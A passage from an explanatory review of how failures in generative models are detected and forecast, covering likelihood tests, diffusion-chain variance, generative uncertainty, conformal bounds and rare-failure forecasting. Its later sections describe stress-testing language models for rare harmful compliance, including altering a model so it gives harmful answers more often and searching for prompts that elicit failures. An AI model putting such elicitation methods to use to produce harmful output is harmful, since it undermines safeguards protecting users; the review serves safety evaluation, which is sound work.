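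Their test compares the average log-likelihood of one or more inputs with the average for the training data, and flags the inputs if the two differ by more than a threshold in either direction. It sets the threshold by repeatedly resampling held-out data. The test detected several of the unfamiliar datasets that plain likelihood had missed, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied greatly between models. It also can't detect a change that leaves the average log-likelihood the same. In the bell-curve example, images in which half the values have a variance of 0.25 and half have a variance of 1.75 would pass.

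Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that neither method would be reliable even if the model had learned the density perfectly, because the density of continuous data depends on how the data is represented. If the side lengths of some squares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every side length has the same density. If one records the areas instead, a square with an area of 0.01 has ten times the density of a square with an area of 1, although neither square has become more or less unusual.

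Le Lan and Dinh also point out that a suitable change of coordinates gives every point the same density, so neither the likelihood nor the typicality test can tell points apart. They conclude that a detector needs explicit assumptions about what counts as unusual. The argument doesn't apply to text, because recoding a sequence of tokens leaves its probability unchanged.

Diffusion models also give high likelihoods to strange images. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that starts from a partly noisy image and looks for a highly likely completion instead of a random one. Starting from high noise, it tended to produce blank images. Moderate noise led to cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons, and low noise led to blurry pictures. All of these had much higher likelihoods than ordinary samples. On a dataset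 of faces, an image's likelihood had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in it, and blurring an image raised its likelihood. A check that flags only low likelihoods would therefore miss a video that loses its textures as errors accumulate.

*Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) reports that a flow model gave very high likelihoods to sketches and artistic renditions, which were rare in its training data. Likelihood is therefore especially misleading in sparse regions, where a warning about unreliable samples would be most useful.

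### Watching the chain

A diffusion model's intermediate steps carry information that the finished image does not. At every step, the predicted noise implies a prediction of the final image:

x̂₀(t) = (x(t) − √(1 − α(t)) · ε(t)) / √α(t)

Here x(t) is the noisy image at step t, ε(t) is the predicted noise, and α(t) is the share of the variance that comes from the original picture. Aithal and colleagues found that this prediction settles down for good samples but keeps moving for samples that end up between modes. Their detector is its variance over a window of steps from T₁ to T₂, where m is the average prediction in the window:

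Hal(x) = (1/|T₂ − T₁|) · Σ (x̂₀(t) − m)²

If the predictions for a single number are 1.01, 1.00 and 1.00, their variance is about 0.00002. If they are 1.20, 1.35 and 1.50, it is 0.015. The window over which the variance is computed has to cover the steps in which the model settles on a mode. That window was the last 15 of 1,000 steps for single numbers, the last 20 for points on a plane, and steps 850 to 700 for pictures of shapes, with steps counted down from pure noise.

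The detector removed 96% of bad samples on the grid of clusters and kept 95% of good ones. The next table adds a calculation of what it would achieve for the other three datasets if bad samples were as common as Aithal and colleagues found for shapes, and as Bhosale and colleagues found in their ordinary models for hands and single numbers.

| Data | Bad samples removed | Good samples kept | Share of bad samples before | Good samples among those rejected | Share of bad samples after |
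|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 95% | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% | 23% | 44% | 7% |
| Single numbers | 95% | 98% | 0.005% | 99.8% | 0.0003% |

Of 1,000 pictures of shapes, 50 are bad. On average, the detector rejects 47.5 bad pictures and 47.5 good ones, so half of the rejected pictures are good. Only 2.5 of the remaining 905 are bad. When the samples are single numbers instead of pictures, the detector rejects about 400 good samples for each bad one. Rejecting that many good samples is acceptable when generating a new one takes almost no effort, but not when a person has to review every alarm.

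The result for hands is the least certain. Aithal and colleagues report manually labelling 130 images, but their counts of 88 good and 40 bad images add up to 128. With only 40 bad images, a measured removal rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate between about 65% and 89%.

They also used the detector to filter training data. When they repeatedly trained a model on its own samples from the grid of 25 clusters, the clusters had nearly merged into one by the 20th generation. Removing the samples with the highest variance before each round kept the number of stray samples lower than removing samples at random. On handwritten digits, this filtering slowed the decline in quality.

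A signal from the middle of the chain can also flag errors that the model later corrects. Chandran and colleagues measured how sharply the score bends at each pixel. In most pictures with a repeated shape, this measure peaked between steps 600 and 800 of 1,000, and its highest values were on the faulty shapes. But it also peaked in some pictures where a faulty shape appeared midway and then vanished, leaving a correct result. Rejecting every sample with a peak would therefore discard some correct pictures.

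Signals like these probably work best for mode interpolation, where the sampler's predictions fluctuate between two outcomes. When a model draws eight clear parentheses in an invalid order, its predictions may never fluctuate this way, so they could settle as early as those for a correct image.

### Estimating a generator's uncertainty

A more general approach asks how much the output would change if the model had learned slightly different parameters from the same data. Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, estimate this without retraining:

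1. They fit a bell curve around the parameters of the network's last layer, wider where the training data constrain a parameter less.
2. They draw five sets of parameters from this curve and generate an image with each, always from the same random noise.
3. They pass the images through CLIP, a network that turns pictures into numbers describing their content, and measure how far these numbers spread.

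A wide spread means that the same noise produces different pictures under equally plausible parameters. Measuring the spread in pixels instead made the estimate depend mostly on how cluttered the background was.

In the main test, they generated 12,000 ImageNet images and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. The table gives the results for one of their two models. BayesDiff is an earlier method that tracks pixel uncertainty through the whole chain. The realism score measures how close an image's features are to those of real images.

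| How the 10,000 images were chosen | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.46 | 60.9% | 73.8% |
| BayesDiff | 9.16 | 61.8% | 73.7% |
| Generative uncertainty | 7.89 | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Realism score | 8.24 | 70.3% | 69.1% |

A perfect filter would have discarded 2,000 of the roughly 4,700 images that failed the precision test, raising precision to 73%. Generative uncertainty achieved about a quarter of that gain. The realism score achieved about three quarters, but it had an advantage because it measures nearly the same thing as precision. Generative uncertainty also required 250 extra network evaluations per image, on top of the 50 needed to generate it. On the other model tested, a version with 25 extra evaluations kept most of the benefit.

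Both filters lowered recall, so some kinds of real image became rarer in the selection. *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (2026) reports the same trade-off for a related type of generator. Its low-uncertainty images of teddy bears often show centred toys on plain backgrounds. Such a filter can improve average quality by discarding unusual images, including correct ones from sparse regions. *Uncertainty Estimation for Molecular Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the approach to three-dimensional molecules, measuring uncertainty by how much the noise predictions vary along the chain. High uncertainty was again associated with low quality.

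These tests judge quality by statistics or general appearance. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's uncertainty with the correctness of its output. The model takes an ordinary CT scan of the abdomen and generates the scan that would have resulted if the patient had been injected with contrast dye. It also outlines the channel through which blood flows in the aorta, and the researchers compared this outline with the one from the patient's real contrast scan.

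One study tested six uncertainty methods on 1,316 image slices from 20 patients. It measured each method's AUROC, the probability that a failed image receives a higher uncertainty than a successful one. A useless method scores 0.5. Four of the six exceeded 0.9 for severe failures, in which the two outlines overlapped poorly. The AUROC fell steadily as the standard for success became stricter, so uncertainty identified terrible images well but ranked good ones poorly. One of the best methods switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the result changes. BayesDiff did no better than chance at finding wrong pixels.

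Ou and colleagues then tested on scans of 61 patients from five other sites, and the quality of the alarms stayed largely the same. Some of these patients had stents, metal tubes that support the artery, which the training data lacked. Five methods separated slices with stents from the rest with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85. These figures are less certain than those from the main test because the stent slices came from only 18 patients and automated tools drew the reference outlines, which people then reviewed.

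### Disagreement between repeated answers

One way to check a text model is to ask it the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and treat disagreement as a warning. This should work well for facts the model never learned. If a model guesses a stranger's birthday uniformly at random, two of its answers will match about once in 365 tries. The method should work badly when the samples share an error, and so does voting, because the samples agree on a wrong answer. It also gives false alarms on questions with many good answers, since correct answers can differ.

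Repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) studied language models that produce text by denoising, and looked for signals of uncertainty within a single run, such as how much the draft's meaning changes between steps. Combinations of these signals performed nearly as well as strong sampling-based methods, and one version added about a hundredth as much running time.

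### Conformal guarantees

Uncertainty scores rank outputs but don't measure how often outputs are wrong. *Conformal prediction* turns any error measure into an error bound that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose a model restores blurred photographs, and a developer has the sharp originals of 99 test photographs. The developer measures the largest pixel error in each restoration and sorts the 99 errors. If the 90th smallest is 12 grey levels, there is at least a 90% probability that every pixel in a new restoration will be within 12 levels of the truth.

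The proof assumes only that the 100 photographs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the margin is wider.

Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose 5% of a weather model's calibration cases are strong storms and its error margin fails on every one of them. The margin can still reach 90% coverage overall by covering 94.7% of the other cases. If storms make up 20% of cases in a later season, coverage drops to 76%. The guarantee no longer applies because the calibration cases and the new cases are not exchangeable, and the method gives no warning of this.

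A calibrated error margin is reliable only when the calibration cases resemble the cases it is used on, and an iterative generator breaks this condition because it uses its own output as input. For example, a forecaster who calibrates a weather model on six-hour steps from true weather gets an error margin that applies only to such steps. The second step of a rollout starts from the model's own forecast, so the margin no longer applies. Calibrating on the errors of finished ten-day forecasts avoids this problem, provided that the dates are far enough apart to be nearly independent and future weather resembles past weather.

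Conformal methods also need a true answer to measure errors against. Jazbec and colleagues note that work applying them to diffusion models has therefore concentrated on tasks such as deblurring, and that the methods can't directly detect a poor generated image when there is no reference to compare it with.

### Forecasting rare failures

Counting failures is an impractical way to assess a generator that will run millions of times. A 99% success rate still means about 10,000 failures in a million runs, and supporting a rate of 99.9999% would take about three million test runs without a failure.

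Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extract more information from each test. Instead of recording whether one answer to a prompt was harmful, they estimate the probability p that the prompt produces the harmful behaviour. This number is informative even when it is tiny. The probability that n prompts, with one answer each, produce at least one harmful answer is

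1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A million prompts with p = 0.000001 each therefore carry a combined risk of 63%, although none is dangerous alone. The highest values of p matter most, and Jones and colleagues found that these grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed them. Extending the line gives the highest score, and so the highest p, to expect in a larger set. The table shows an invented example in which the first two rows are test results.

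| Number of prompts | Probability of harm for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |

In this example, the power of ten shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, from 8 to 6 to 4.5.

The method was tested on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using results from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, but some missed by far more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out other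 ways of giving the same information.

The forecast depends on the line staying straight beyond the test, and on the test including the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when these assumptions fail. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 1% chance of including one, while ten billion prompts in use would include about 100. Results on other prompts give little information about this kind, so the forecast comes out too low. On real user prompts that a dataset marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest probability of an offensive first word for all eleven models tested.

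Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model until its failures follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, one of which involved an agent that has to avoid rare traps. The improvement was smaller on the toxic prompts. The method does not help with a kind of input that is missing from both training and testing.

Other methods make failures more frequent, then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, samples from this version, and reweights the results to match the original. The method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt from 500 samples. The original model would usually give no harmful answers in that many samples.

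Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply a similar idea to prompts. They find, for instance, the worst tenth of a set of prompts, generate new ones similar to these, and repeat. After six rounds they reach an event with a probability of about one in a million. They used this method to study answers that run on far too long or fall into repetition, both typical failures of long chains. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and the estimates changed substantially when they used another one. They therefore present the figures as a way to compare models, not as rates to expect in use.

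### What a sound assessment reports

The most useful measure is the success rate of complete rollouts at the length users will need. Predicting it from shorter tests requires an assumption about how the failure rate changes with length. Suppose 1% of 500-step runs fail. If the failure rate per step is constant, about 2% of 1,000-step runs will fail. If it grows in proportion to length, as in the steeper accuracy cliffs, about 4% will.

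An assessment should also report results separately for each region of the data. If strong storms or rare diseases make up 2% of cases, 300 random rollouts will include about six of them, and even if all six succeed, they support a success rate of only 61%. Testers should therefore sample such regions deliberately, with about 300 rollouts in each to support 99%, and then weight the results by how common each region is in use. Overall scores can completely hide differences between regions, as they did for the weather models trained without strong storms.

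A test result should be reported with the test's limits, including where the inputs came from, which conditions the testers left out, how many rollouts shared a task, and who or what judged success. If a grader overlooks one failure in ten, 300 apparent successes support a failure rate of at most 1.1% instead of 1%. If a filter removes doubtful outputs, readers need to know what share it removes and from which regions.

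Each result also applies only to the configuration tested. A new sampler can change the amplification factor even if the model's parameters stay the same, and a longer history can make a video model drift faster. After either change, the developer has to run the rollouts again, because the old ones are no longer evidence for the system in use.
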